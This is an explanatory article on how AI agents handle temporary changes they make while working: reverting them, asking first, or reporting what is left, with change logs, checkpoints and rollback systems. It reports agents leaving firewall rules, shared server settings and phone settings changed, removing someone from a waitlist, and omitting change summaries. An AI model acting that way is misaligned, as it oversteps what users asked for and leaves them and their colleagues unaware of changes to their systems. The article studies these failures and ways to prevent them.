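# Temporary changes made by AI agents: revert them, ask first, or report what is left

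## Temporary changes and the three ways to handle them

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or operating a computer's screen. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for agents that write software. A program called the harness executes each command the model issues and passes the output back, and this cycle may run hundreds of times during a task. The commands run on the user's machine with the user's privileges, so the agent can alter nearly anything the user can, unless the harness restricts it.

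Many of the changes an agent makes are temporary changes, which it makes only as steps towards the task and not as part of the result the user asked for. For example, an agent looking for a fault may turn a setting off to see whether the fault goes away, or write a small program just to print an error message. The baseline is the state of the user's files, settings and running programs just before the agent began. Reverting a changed item means putting it back to its baseline value. An agent may end its work with a cleanup, in which it reverts its temporary changes and deletes its scratch files, the files it made for its own use along the way. A leftover change is a temporary change still in place after the agent has finished.

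Agents leave things behind often enough that researchers have begun to count them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for coding agents, counts a new file against the agent if nobody requested it. It excludes temporary files that the agent removed before it finished and cache files that code writes when it runs. A separate measure covers needless changes to the machine's environment, such as newly installed packages or altered system settings.

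### An example with four changes

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing connection test, an automatic check that a program can reach a database on a test server. While it looks for the cause, the agent makes four changes:

- (a) It writes two scratch scripts, one to print the full error message and one to repeat the connection attempt every few seconds.
- (b) It upgrades a library, the package of ready-made code through which the program talks to the database, in case the old version has a bug.
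- (c) It switches off a firewall rule on the developer's computer, to see whether the rule blocks the connection.
- (d) It changes a setting on the test server, which the developer shares with colleagues. The server now waits 120 seconds instead of 30 before it drops a slow connection.

The agent then finds and corrects a mistake in the code that opens the connection. The test passes, and the agent stops with all four changes still in place.

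Even a careful agent can make all of these changes. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for people who write instructions for the company's Claude models, notes that recent models create scratch scripts without being asked and that these scripts can improve the outcome. The guide also includes a line that developers can add to their instructions so that the model deletes such files at the end. The other three changes were reasonable ways to test a possible cause. The changes become a problem only once the agent has found the real cause.

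### Telling a leftover change from the requested result

The corrected code differs from the baseline just as the firewall rule does, but the developer obviously wants to keep it. Comparing the machine before and after therefore only identifies candidates for cleanup. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) raises this objection to training methods that penalise an agent for departing from a baseline. Because these baselines do not reflect human preferences, the penalty may apply to every side effect, including those that people would not mind.

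A better criterion comes from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), a study of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The paper compares two toy cases. In the first, an agent has to go from a house to a store. It must open the door to get out, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. In the second, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If training also compares the world with one in which the agent had done nothing, the agent may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

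When an agent closes the door or puts the vase back, it undoes its own action, which this literature calls offsetting. Closing the door is sensible, but putting the vase back is absurd. Krakovna and colleagues explain the difference by whether the effect is part of the task's objective. Saving the vase was the task, whereas opening the door was only a way to get to the store.

By that criterion, the firewall rule and the scratch scripts are temporary changes. The library upgrade is harder to classify because the agent wrote its fix with the new version installed, and the fix may not work on the old one. The agent can check by reinstalling the old version and rerunning the test. A pass would show that the fix doesn't need the upgrade, but the developer might still want to keep it, perhaps because they were already planning to upgrade.

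The early work did not find a general rule for such cases. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), on penalties that discourage an agent from disturbing its surroundings, called offsetting an unsolved problem, because a new baseline would have to allow desirable offsetting while preventing the undesirable kind. It also noted that some tasks have no distinct state that marks their completion. This makes leftovers hard to identify, since a temporary change becomes a leftover only when the agent has finished. If the developer comes back ten minutes later with a second question about the same connection, the scratch scripts are useful again.

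An agent built on a language model can use the wording of the request, which those simpler agents could not. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) describe a user who has ocean sounds playing and asks for fewer distractions while reading. An agent that turns the sounds off should turn them on again afterwards, because the user had chosen them and "while I read" sets a limit on the change. If the user had only asked to disable background sounds, restoring them would be a mistake. The hard part, they note, is inferring from the phrasing whether a change is temporary. A request to fix a failing test does not indicate whether changes to libraries or servers should be temporary.

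### When other people change things too

On a shared system, restoring the baseline can undo other people's changes. Suppose a colleague sets the server's limit to 60 seconds while the agent is still working. If the agent then restores the baseline value of 30, it erases the colleague's change along with its own. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of research on agents that disturb the world as little as possible, calls this the interference problem, in which an agent that aims at the initial state has an incentive to undo whatever other people have done since.

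The review also describes a second baseline, the world in which the agent had never acted. If *s*₀ is the state at the start and *T*∅ is one time step in which the agent does nothing, then after *t* steps the first baseline is still *s*₀, while the second is the result of applying *T*∅ to *s*₀ *t* times. The second baseline therefore includes whatever other people did in the meantime. If the colleague would have made the same choice anyway, the setting is 30 seconds in the first baseline and 60 in the second. The second is closer to what people want here, but an agent can only estimate it, since nobody can rerun the afternoon without the agent. Before reverting item (d), a cautious agent would at least check that the setting is still 120 seconds, the value it chose.

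### What each option does with the four changes

At the end of a task, an agent can revert its temporary changes without asking. It can ask first with a confirmation prompt, which stops the agent until the user approves or refuses. Or it can leave the changes and list them in an end-of-task report, the part of its final message that names every change still in place.

| Change | Revert without asking | Ask first | Leave and report |
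|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two scratch scripts | Deletes both | Asks whether to delete them | Keeps both and gives their locations |
| (b) Upgraded library | Reinstalls the old version | Asks which version to keep | Keeps the new version and gives both version numbers |
| (c) Firewall rule | Switches it on again | Leaves it off until the user answers | Leaves it off and names the rule |
| (d) Shared server setting | Sets the limit back to 30 seconds | Asks whether to restore 30 seconds | Leaves 120 seconds and gives the old value |

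The main risk of reverting is that the agent undoes a change someone wants to keep. If the corrected code needs the new library, reinstalling the old one breaks the fix, possibly after the agent has announced success. A colleague may have started a long job that depends on the 120 seconds. Even deleting the scripts carries some risk, because the developer might have wanted to keep the one that prints the full error.

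Asking avoids these mistakes but interrupts the developer. If the developer has left the desk, the firewall rule stays off until they return and answer. Frequent questions also cause habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt they have seen many times. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could lead users to approve every request automatically. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a comparable document for the Claude models, lists needless check-ins during simple tasks among the habits that make a model annoying and less useful, but it also says the model should ask when there is genuine ambiguity.

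The agent can also ask earlier, before it makes the change. Anthropic offers developers a sample instruction under which the model takes local, reversible steps freely but asks before it modifies shared infrastructure. Under that instruction, the developer would have heard about item (d) before it could affect any colleague.

If the agent only reports a change, the report may go unnoticed. The developer might see that the test passes, skim the message and close the window, leaving the firewall rule off for the next three months. Some agents may not list the changes at all. Anthropic notes that its recent models may skip detailed summaries unless the instructions call for them. Even when the report is complete, the colleagues who use the test server never receive it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, calls this kind of harm to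 outsiders "displaced effects". In its example, an agent testing the functions of a booking system removed another member from a waitlist. When the user asked it to undo this, the agent replied that it could not restore the place.

An agent need not treat all four items the same way, and the consequences of a wrong guess are very different for a scratch script and a firewall rule.

### Who knows what

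Choosing whether to revert a change, ask first or report it is hard because neither the agent nor the user has all the facts. The agent has a record of the commands it ran, but often cannot tell which of their effects the user would like to keep. If it installed a library without the user's knowledge, for example, the user could say at once whether to keep it, but only after learning that it was there.

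More careful instructions would only partly help. Anthropic distinguishes what a user asks for from the deeper goal behind the request, and both of these from "background desiderata", the unstated standards that a response should meet. Users might not mention these standards even if asked to spell out their goals. Wanting the firewall restored is very probably one of them, since few people would think to include it in a request about a test. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects a model acting as an agent to fill in missing details itself while keeping its effects on the real world under control.

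The agent's knowledge also has gaps. Zhong and colleagues argue that neither the user nor the agent can reliably tell what a command does to the files on a machine. In their example, an ordinary command to build a program looks harmless on the screen, but if one of the program's components is malicious, its build script can read the user's private login key and rewrite the command line's settings. Unnoticed changes are also common without malicious code. Upgrading one library frequently brings in new versions of several others, so an agent that remembers "I upgraded the library" may not know the full extent of item (b).

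The three options differ in how they deal with missing knowledge. If the agent asks first, it learns what the user wants before it acts. If it reports what is left, the user learns what the agent knows but then has to do the work. An agent that reverts the changes without asking relies on its own guess about what the user wants, and neither side learns anything from the other.

### Reverting and saying so

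People who object to an agent that "silently reverts" its changes may be objecting to the reverting or to the silence. Whether to revert a change and whether to tell the user are separate decisions. An agent can restore the firewall rule or leave it off, and in either case it can tell the user or not. In the example, the agent left the rule off and didn't tell the user.

Reverting and reporting is thus a fourth option besides the three in the table. The agent deletes the scripts, reinstalls the old library, switches the rule back on and restores the server's limit, and its final message lists each step with the value before and after. OpenAI recommends something similar for irreversible steps, suggesting that the model document what it did and outline how to reverse it. For the library, one line would be enough to say that the agent tried the new version and went back to the old one, and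 to give the command for installing the new one again.

An agent that reverts a change and reports it is still acting on a guess, and may undo something the developer wanted. But unlike with a silent revert, the developer can discover the mistake and knows how to correct it. This only helps if somebody reads the message and the developer can make the change again, which may be impossible if the agent deleted the only copy of a script.

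## How often agents leave temporary changes in place

Published estimates of how often agents leave temporary changes in place range from under 1% for code to over 60% for phone settings. The studies counted different things and tested different models, and none covers all four changes in the database example.

### Phone settings that stayed changed

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built *Implicit Intelligence* to test whether agents meet requirements that users expect but don't state. It has 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. Each has a short request, three to five apps or settings the agent can act on, and a list of pass conditions the agent never sees. A language model simulates the phone by applying written rules to each action and returning the result. The agent works until it declares the task complete or reaches 50 steps, and it passes only if it meets every condition. The best of the 16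 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

The two researchers examined runs that had met some of the conditions but not all, to find out why models failed. They found that the agent did not restore the baseline in 58% of scenarios involving temporary changes (across 7 models) and made no plan to revert in 64% of time-limited requests (across 10 models).

The first count includes the reader with the ocean sounds. Agents turned the sounds off so that the user could read in silence, and never turned them back on. The second count includes a user who asked for less motion on the screen while editing a video. Reduce Motion is an accessibility setting that affects the whole phone, and the user's calendar showed that the editing session would end in two hours. Agents switched the setting on but didn't schedule a time to switch it off.

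Some agents could have avoided the problem by choosing a narrower tool. Across 4 models, agents changed a phone-wide setting in 43% of the scenarios where they could have used a narrower tool. One user wanted to read the small print on a map in a PDF file. Agents enlarged the text in every app, which did not enlarge the map, or inverted the phone's colours. The phone's Magnifier would have enlarged the map and left no setting to restore.

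### How much weight the phone figures can bear

The 58% and 64% figures come from an analysis of 156 partly failed runs, so they aren't failure rates for ordinary use. The analysis left out fully successful runs, which probably makes both percentages too high, but it also left out runs that met no condition at all, so this isn't certain. The paper doesn't give the number of scenarios behind either percentage. It also doesn't explain whether the remaining models restored the baseline or contributed no relevant runs.

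The scenarios are deliberately harder than average. One model drafted each scenario and another attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model made the scenario harder. After human review, the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one scored 100%. This excluded any request that all the models handled correctly, and there are presumably many of those in everyday use.

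The researchers also did not let the agents ask questions, because many assistants work in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome. But a single question, such as "Shall I turn the sounds back on when you've finished reading?", would have settled the matter, and the figures don't measure how many agents would have asked it.

Developers have since replaced the models in the study, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. There appears to be no published rerun on the models of late 2026. The original results also show no trend to extrapolate from. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of all scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. More thinking time raised the pass rate by about 1.5 percentage points for two of the six models compared and lowered it for the other four.

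In both counts, as in the ocean-sounds case, restoring the original state is right only when the user's wording implies a temporary need, so each failure depends on how that wording is interpreted. The reviewers had to agree unanimously on what a scenario required, which makes a misreading less likely, but a real user might have meant something else.

These cases also differ from the firewall rule. The user asked for less motion until a set date, so the change was part of the requested result. The agent had finished its work long before that date and needed a timer to undo the change, whereas a developer's agent can switch the firewall rule back on as soon as it has its answer. The phone figures therefore measure a related skill that is probably harder.

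### Debugging code in finished patches

For code, the evidence is newer and much more favourable. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 patches (the sets of code changes that agents hand in) from 18 recent models. Each patch solved its task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks based on real problem reports from the code-hosting site GitHub.

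The researchers replayed each run edit by edit to find which step wrote each line. They then divided the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines and reran the task's tests with each block reverted on its own. A block was unneeded if the tests still passed without it. By this definition, a line that prints an error message would normally be unneeded. Finally, the researchers used simple rules and a language model to label the step that last changed each block, for example as reproducing the fault, testing a hypothesis or writing the fix.

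Debugging steps produced only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks of code (3.9%), and those blocks appeared in 55 patches (0.8% of all patches). Steps that wrote the fix itself produced 83% of the unneeded code. Before the main experiments, Goel and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging. The debugging share was similar, at 3.7%, on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages.

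Scratch files may be more common than these numbers suggest. The researchers set aside another 4,676 blocks from debugging steps because they were in test files. They treated these as regression tests, which check that a fault does not return and which a developer may want to keep. But they identified test files partly by name, so they would also have set aside a scratch script called test_connection.py. If the agent first wrote a block while debugging and revised it later, they counted it as part of the fix. No person checked the labels, although a second language model agreed with the first on whether a step was debugging for 89.1% of sampled steps.

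Some cleanups were incomplete. The final patches contained 150 blocks of changed code that a cleanup step was the last to touch, and 79 of these were unneeded as far as the tests could detect. A complete revert would have left no block in the patch, because the file would match the original again.

The study covers only successful runs, and an agent that gives up halfway may leave more behind. A patch also contains only changes to the project's files. In the database example, it would show the scratch scripts if the agent had saved them inside the project, but not the firewall rule, the setting on the test server or the library installed on the developer's machine.

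### Live projects, settings and running programs

There appears to be no published count of how often agents leave behind scratch files, debugging code or running programs when developers use them for their own work. The available evidence is mostly complaints and precautions. In the forum thread *Why is Claude 4 on Cursor suddenly creating new files for EVERYTHING*, which concerns older models, one developer described an agent as littering the working environment with temporary scripts.

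*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding agent whose instructions require it to delete temporary files, because they otherwise accumulate in the project. The agent must then list the contents of its scratch folder to confirm that the files are gone, and it may not declare success while any remain. Developers who write such rules have presumably seen the problem often, but we can't infer a rate from that. If many products have similar rules, the low figures for code may be partly due to the instructions as well as the models.

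Researchers have started to look at the rest of the machine. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), an agent starts from whatever state a failed predecessor left, which can include installed software, configuration and running processes. The benchmark measures how well the second agent copes with that state, but not how often the first one leaves changes behind. *LegacyWorld* (2026) tests agents that operate old office software through its screens. It inspects the machine after every run because experts in healthcare and administration had pointed out that failed runs can leave lasting changes in files and records.

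Most evidence about unrequested changes in business software comes from tests that were not designed to find them. The checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) confirmed that the requested result existed, but not that everything else was unchanged. One agent passed despite creating two records when the user had asked for one. The researchers audited the state-changing requests in about 5,800 runs and found that unrequested writes were rare. Each task involved one platform and one session, and the researchers expected side effects to matter more in harder work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs on office tasks, but these include much more than leftover temporary changes.

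### Forgetting the last step

People also forget remaining steps, such as tidying up, once they have met their main goal. Psychologists call this a post-completion error. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, give the example of leaving a bank card in the cash machine after taking the money.

They explained the error by the limits of working memory, the small store in which people keep their current goals active. People find it easier to remember the steps toward a goal while the goal is unmet. Once it is met, they lose that support for any remaining step and are more likely to forget it if they have other things to remember. In the laboratory, volunteers operated a simulated weapon called a phaser and had to switch off its tracking after destroying the target. Some did a memory task at the same time, and this added load mattered most for people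 with a small working memory. *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding*, a later simulation study, puts this interaction between load and capacity at 45%. It also cites an experiment with a simulated stock-trading task, in which interruptions had a 30% effect on post-completion errors.

Many banks dealt with the problem by having the machine return the card before it pays out the money. Similarly, an agent could switch the firewall rule back on as soon as it knows the firewall isn't the cause, so that it doesn't have to remember to do so when the test passes.

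Unlike a person relying on a small memory, an agent can reread the whole record of its work, at least until the harness shortens that record to save space. But it may still not act on an unfinished step in the record.

### Remembering to act later

Prospective memory is remembering to do something at a later moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests it in agents with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any deferred task is due. A deferred task might be to take medication at 21:00 or to book an appointment when a slot opens. The menu of actions includes decoys, and some cues are visible only if the agent checks the clock or its email.

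The score is 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of due tasks the agent carried out, *FP* is the number of actions it took when they weren't due, and *FN* is the number of due tasks it missed. For example, an agent that carries out 8 of 10 due tasks and takes 4 actions that aren't due scores 16/22, or 73%.

The best of eight configurations averaged 65.1% over eight models, with GPT-5.4 reaching 79.1%. When a task was announced on one day and became due on another, no configuration averaged above 50%. With an automatic reminder every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking for cues, the number of actions taken at the wrong time rose from 199 to 489 across the eight models, and the average score fell from 60.0% to 57.8%. In a debugging task, acting at the wrong time could mean restoring the firewall rule in the middle of the test that needed it off.

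Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, used PM-Bench to compare ways of keeping an agent aware of what remains to be done. They also built a test in which a user directs a purchasing project, asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished steps again. The table shows their results for Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model, on ten-step purchasing projects.

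| What the agent gets | Purchasing projects completed without error | PM-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation so far | 25% | 63% |
| An up-to-date checklist at every turn | 32% | 72% |
| An instruction at every turn, such as "already done" | 68% | 72% |
| The instruction, plus a program that blocks wrong actions | 98% | 55% |

Blocking worked very well on the purchasing projects, where the record determines whether a step is allowed. It worked badly on PM-Bench, where the blocking program had to infer from free text whether the right moment had come. The program blocked about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were in fact due. With the larger Qwen3-235B, the simple checklist did best on PM-Bench, at 77% compared with 70–72% for the stronger methods.

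Cleanup resembles the purchasing projects in that a record can show which changes are still in place. But a program that only blocks actions cannot make an agent revert a change it has forgotten. It can, however, stop the agent from declaring that it has finished while the record lists a change that the agent has neither reverted nor reported. The rule in *KISS Sorcar* has the same form, but it is an instruction that the agent could disobey.

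Neither PM-Bench nor the purchasing test includes an agent undoing its own temporary changes, so their results are only indirect evidence about cleanup. Both are also easier in one way, because the user tells the agent what it has to do. Nobody tells the debugging agent to restore the firewall rule, so it has to plan that itself when it switches the rule off. Checks that cover only the requested result give it no credit for restoring the rule. If developers train agents on similar checks, an agent that leaves the rule off probably earns the same reward as one that restores it.

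Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found that when a request implied a temporary change, agents rarely checked the existing settings first. Successful runs typically began by querying the current state. An agent that never read the old value cannot restore it, even if it remembers that it should.

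## Recording what was changed and by whom

An agent needs to know the old value whether it reverts a change, asks first, or reports what is left. If it asks "Shall I restore the test server's old limit?" without stating that limit, the developer has to look it up. A final report that gives only the current limit of 120 seconds doesn't help much if the reader doesn't know what is normal for the server. All three options therefore need a change log, a record of each change that the agent writes as it works.

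### What the log contains

Each entry names the changed item precisely enough for a stranger to find it, and gives the old value, the new value and the reason for the change. The time and the way to undo the change are worth adding. So is a status, which starts as "in place" and later becomes "reverted" or "kept". In the database example, the log might look like this just before the cleanup, with every entry still in place:

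| Time | Item | Old value | New value | Reason | How to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | File scratch/print_error.py | Absent | New file, hash 7c1e | Print the full error message | Delete the file |
| 14:04 | File scratch/retry.py | Absent | New file, hash b09d | Repeat the connection attempt | Delete the file |
| 14:09 | Database library and two libraries it needs | 4.1, 2.0, 1.7 | 4.3, 2.2, 1.8 | The old version may have a bug | Reinstall the three old versions |
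| 14:15 | Firewall rule "db-out" on the developer's computer | On | Off | See whether the rule blocks the connection | Switch it on |
| 14:21 | Connection limit on the test server | 30 seconds | 120 seconds | See whether the server gives up too early | Set it to 30 |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anybody edits the file. The agent can fill in the three old library versions only if it listed all the installed versions before the upgrade. "Absent" also counts as an old value, because if a setting was missing and the agent "restores" it by writing in the default, the setting will stay the same when somebody later changes the default.

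The log needs no column for who made each change, because every entry is the agent's own. If an item now matches neither the old nor the new value in its entry, someone or something else has changed it. This works only if any helper agents write to the same log, since the main agent will otherwise mistake their changes for outside ones.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a simpler log in a coding agent called OpenDev. For each file operation, the log records the type (create, modify or delete), the path, the time, an identifier and the file's previous content, which is enough for an undo command. But because it doesn't record the new content, the log alone can't show whether the user has edited the file since the agent changed it. It also misses file changes that are side effects of shell commands, such as when an installation command rewrites the project's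 list of library versions.

### Comparing three values before reverting

Let *B* be the baseline value, *A* the value the agent set, and *C* the current value when the agent is about to revert. A safe revert then takes six steps:

1. Before the change, read the item and save its value in the log as *B*, together with the value the agent intends to set.
2. Make the change and read the item again. Save what the system now holds as *A*, in case it rounded or rejected the intended value.
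3. When the change is no longer needed, read the item once more. This value is *C*.
4. If *C* = *A*, write *B* and read the item again to confirm.
5. If *C* = *B*, do nothing, because the item is already back at its baseline.
6. If *C* is anything else, someone else has changed the item. Leave it alone and ask.

An agent has to save the old value before making a change because the change may destroy it. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents that work on the same data, gives the example of a command that deletes a database and leaves nothing from which to rebuild the data. Each tool in *CoAgent* therefore has three parts. The first saves whatever an undo will need, the second makes the change, and the third is a script that can restore the earlier state at any time.

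Step 5 covers cases in which the change never happened. The agent may have crashed after it wrote the log entry, or a remote service may have returned an error. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that such an error doesn't prove that nothing changed, since the service may have done the work and then failed to confirm it. Reading *C* usually shows whether the change happened.

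Somebody could still change the item after the agent reads *C* and before it writes *B*. Some systems guard against this with a conditional write, such as "set the limit to 30 only if it is still 120". *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, by editing a file after the agent had read it. In all three, a write through the shell overwrote the other edit. Only Claude Code's own file-writing tool refused to write because its copy was out of date. The danger seems small in practice, since real models kept the other edit in all 99 valid runs, either by rereading the file or by adding to its end.

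The comparison works best on the smallest unit that the agent changed. If the agent altered one line of a configuration file and the user altered another, the file as a whole matches neither *A* nor *B*, so an agent that compares whole files will stop and ask unnecessarily. If it compares only the line it changed, it can restore that line and keep the user's edit.

### When the user edits the same setting

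Suppose the developer from the example is also working on the test server that afternoon:

| Time | What happens | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | The agent reads the limit and saves *B* = 30 | 30 |
| 14:21 | The agent sets the limit and saves *A* = 120 | 120 |
| 14:40 | The developer raises the limit for a slow data import | 300 |
| 14:55 | The agent has fixed the test and reads *C* = 300 | 300 |

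An agent that always restores the baseline would set the limit to 30 and could cut off the import. Here *C* matches neither 120 nor 30, so the agent leaves the setting alone and asks: "The limit was 30 seconds when I started, and I set it to 120 at 14:21. It is now 300, and I didn't make that change. Should I leave it?" The developer can answer this without looking anything up. If they want 30, the agent should check that the value is still 300 before changing it.

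If the developer had instead noticed the 120 and put the limit back to 30 themselves, *C* would equal *B* and the agent would have nothing to do.

The procedure fails if the developer sees the limit of 120, finds that it suits the import and leaves it there. *C* then equals *A*, so the agent restores 30. The same happens if a colleague independently sets the limit to 120. Comparing values can show that somebody changed a setting, but not that somebody has come to rely on it. *C* = *A* is therefore weaker grounds for reverting an item that several people use than for reverting a scratch file.

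### Cleanup code and crashes

Programmers have a standard way to make sure that a temporary change ends. In Python and several other languages, a block of code marked "finally" runs after the block before it, even if that block failed with an error. The shell, the program that runs typed commands, has a similar feature called a trap, which runs a chosen command when a script ends. With made-up commands for reading and writing a firewall rule, a script for item (c) could look like this:

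```
old=$(read_rule db-out)
trap 'write_rule db-out "$old"' EXIT
write_rule db-out off
run_connection_test
```

The script saves the old value first, so it doesn't turn on a rule that was already off. It sets the trap before changing the rule, so the trap is already in place to restore the rule when the script turns it off.

But the change can't outlast the script. If the harness starts a new shell for every command, a trap the agent sets in one command fires before the next one begins. An agent that needs the rule off for half an hour of experiments can't use this method. The script also writes back the old value without comparing it with the current one, which is fine when the change lasts a few seconds but risky when it lasts longer.

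If the operating system kills the process outright or the laptop loses power, neither the trap nor the "finally" block runs, and the rule stays off. The old value is also lost, because the script kept it only in memory.

A change log on disk survives the crash. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents that extend themselves, which stores each record before starting the action the record authorises. If it is killed at any point, the next pass can read the log and repair what was left unfinished. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes automatic repair of online services, which also logs the start of a repair, the completion of each action and the final outcome. In the database example, a restarted agent would find the firewall entry with the status "in place", read the rule and continue from step 3.

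OpenDev keeps working if it fails to save a log entry. That is reasonable for an undo command that the user may never need. An agent that relies on the log for cleanup should save each entry to disk before making the change.

### Checkpoints in coding tools

Many coding tools automatically save copies of the project's files, usually called checkpoints, and let the user return to an earlier one. How much a checkpoint covers depends on the tool. The following table covers four coding tools and is based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Cline's *Checkpoints*, Salesforce's *Checkpoints* for Agentforce, and Tabnine's documentation.

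| Tool | When it saves a checkpoint | Does a shell command trigger or enter the checkpoint? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | No | Omits most edits by helper agents; skips linked files when restoring |
| Cline | After each tool use | Yes | Can slow down work in very large projects |
| Agentforce | After each tool use | Yes | Requires Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files |
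| Tabnine | When a file-editing tool runs | No | Saves nothing in the mode that skips approvals; restores all files at once |

The gap for shell commands matters because agents often edit files that way. Anthropic gives the example of `sed -i`, which replaces text inside a file. Anthropic's developer kit generally can't undo such an edit, because it copies a file only when one of its own editing tools is about to change the file. Cline avoids the problem by saving the state of the whole project in a second, hidden Git history after every step. OpenDev also uses a hidden history, to make up for the gaps in its log.

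Checkpoints also expire. Claude Code keeps file copies for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. A developer who finds a leftover change three months later will need another source for the old value.

None of these checkpoints would restore the firewall rule or the server's limit, because they cover files in the project. A tool may also handle other kinds of data separately from those files. Replit, a service for building apps in the browser, reverts the app's database only if the user also chooses that option.

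Even for files, going back to a checkpoint is usually the wrong way to clean up. The developer wants to keep the corrected connection code and delete the scratch scripts, but restoring a checkpoint from before the scripts were created would also remove the fix. Replit warns that a rollback removes every change made after the checkpoint. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this problem on an agent's own software by making one change, then a second, legitimate one, and trying to undo only the first. Restoring the full snapshot, however exact, failed by definition because it erased the second change.

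Checkpoints are still useful for finding *B*. The agent or the user can take the old version of one file from a checkpoint and leave the other files as they are. Here too, it is safer to compare before restoring. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, doesn't track the user's manual edits in its checkpoints, so a restore might not preserve them.

### Remote systems and actions that nobody can undo

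The test server belongs to the company, and the agent can't take a snapshot of it. The agent can undo a request only by sending another one that reverses it. Engineers call this a compensating action.

*AtomicFaaS* (2026) contrasts undoing an operation in a database with undoing one that runs across several services. A database controls all the data in an operation, so it can restore every original value if the operation fails. When an operation runs across several services, no single system controls all the data. The usual solution is a saga, which divides the work into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. Reverse order is sensible for cleanup too, since a later change may depend on an earlier one.

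Other people can see and act on the changed value until the compensating action runs, and that action doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. While the limit was 120 seconds instead of 30, for example, the server may have kept slow connections open that it would otherwise have dropped.

Some actions have no compensating action. On some servers, the repeated connection attempts from the agent's second scratch script would trigger an alert e-mail to an administrator, and deleting the script would not recall the e-mail. *Rebooting Microreboot* sorts actions in advance into those the system can safely repeat, those it can compensate for and those it cannot undo. In *CoAgent*, developers mark tools that send external mail or make payments as unrecoverable, and the system does not run them until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

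*Atomix* (2026) measured how much difference such a delay makes. The researchers ran workflows that included an e-mail and aborted them in five ways, such as through a failed tool or a timeout, with 100 trials for each. With compensation, the unwanted e-mail still went out in four of the five kinds of abort. With a return to a checkpoint and a retry, it went out in two of the five, because the second attempt sent the message again. When the system held the e-mail until the rest of the work had succeeded, no unwanted e-mail went out. This delay depends on tools being labelled correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the e-mail tool, 60% of the unwanted messages went out.

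A change log should mark an action that can't be undone as irreversible when the agent takes it, so that the agent doesn't promise a cleanup it can't deliver. Ways to roll back changes are still rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found them in only 27 of 435 works.

### Planarian: restoring files, programs and remote data together

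Restoring only some of the changes can leave the data inconsistent. In *PLANARIAN*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. If the user restores only the local files, the report disappears but the corrections remain. Their system, Planarian, saves the database and the local files together as one version, which they call a statepoint.

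The agent's commands run in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. To create a statepoint, Planarian waits for any command in progress to finish, then freezes the container. It saves the memory of the running programs and takes a snapshot of the files, in both cases storing only what has changed since the last statepoint. It also records the current position in the list of requests the agent has sent to the remote database. The statepoint is valid only if every part succeeds.

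For the remote part, all requests pass through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the database. For each change, the proxy copies the rows that will be affected, lets the change run, and records which rows the change touched or added. The database carries out all three steps together or not at all. To undo the change, the proxy writes back the copied rows and deletes the added ones. It rejects any request it couldn't undo.

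A rollback stops the container, undoes the remote changes in reverse order, restores the files and restarts the programs as they were. It keeps the agent's conversation and adds a note about the rollback, so that the agent still knows what it tried and why it failed.

To measure the cost, Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's commands once and replayed them with and without Planarian, saving a statepoint after each step:

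| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full copies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 tasks on a remote database | 3% | Not measured |

Saving a statepoint adds little time, partly because Planarian can do it while the agent waits for the model's next reply. With so little delay, an agent could save its state after every command, at least in work of this kind.

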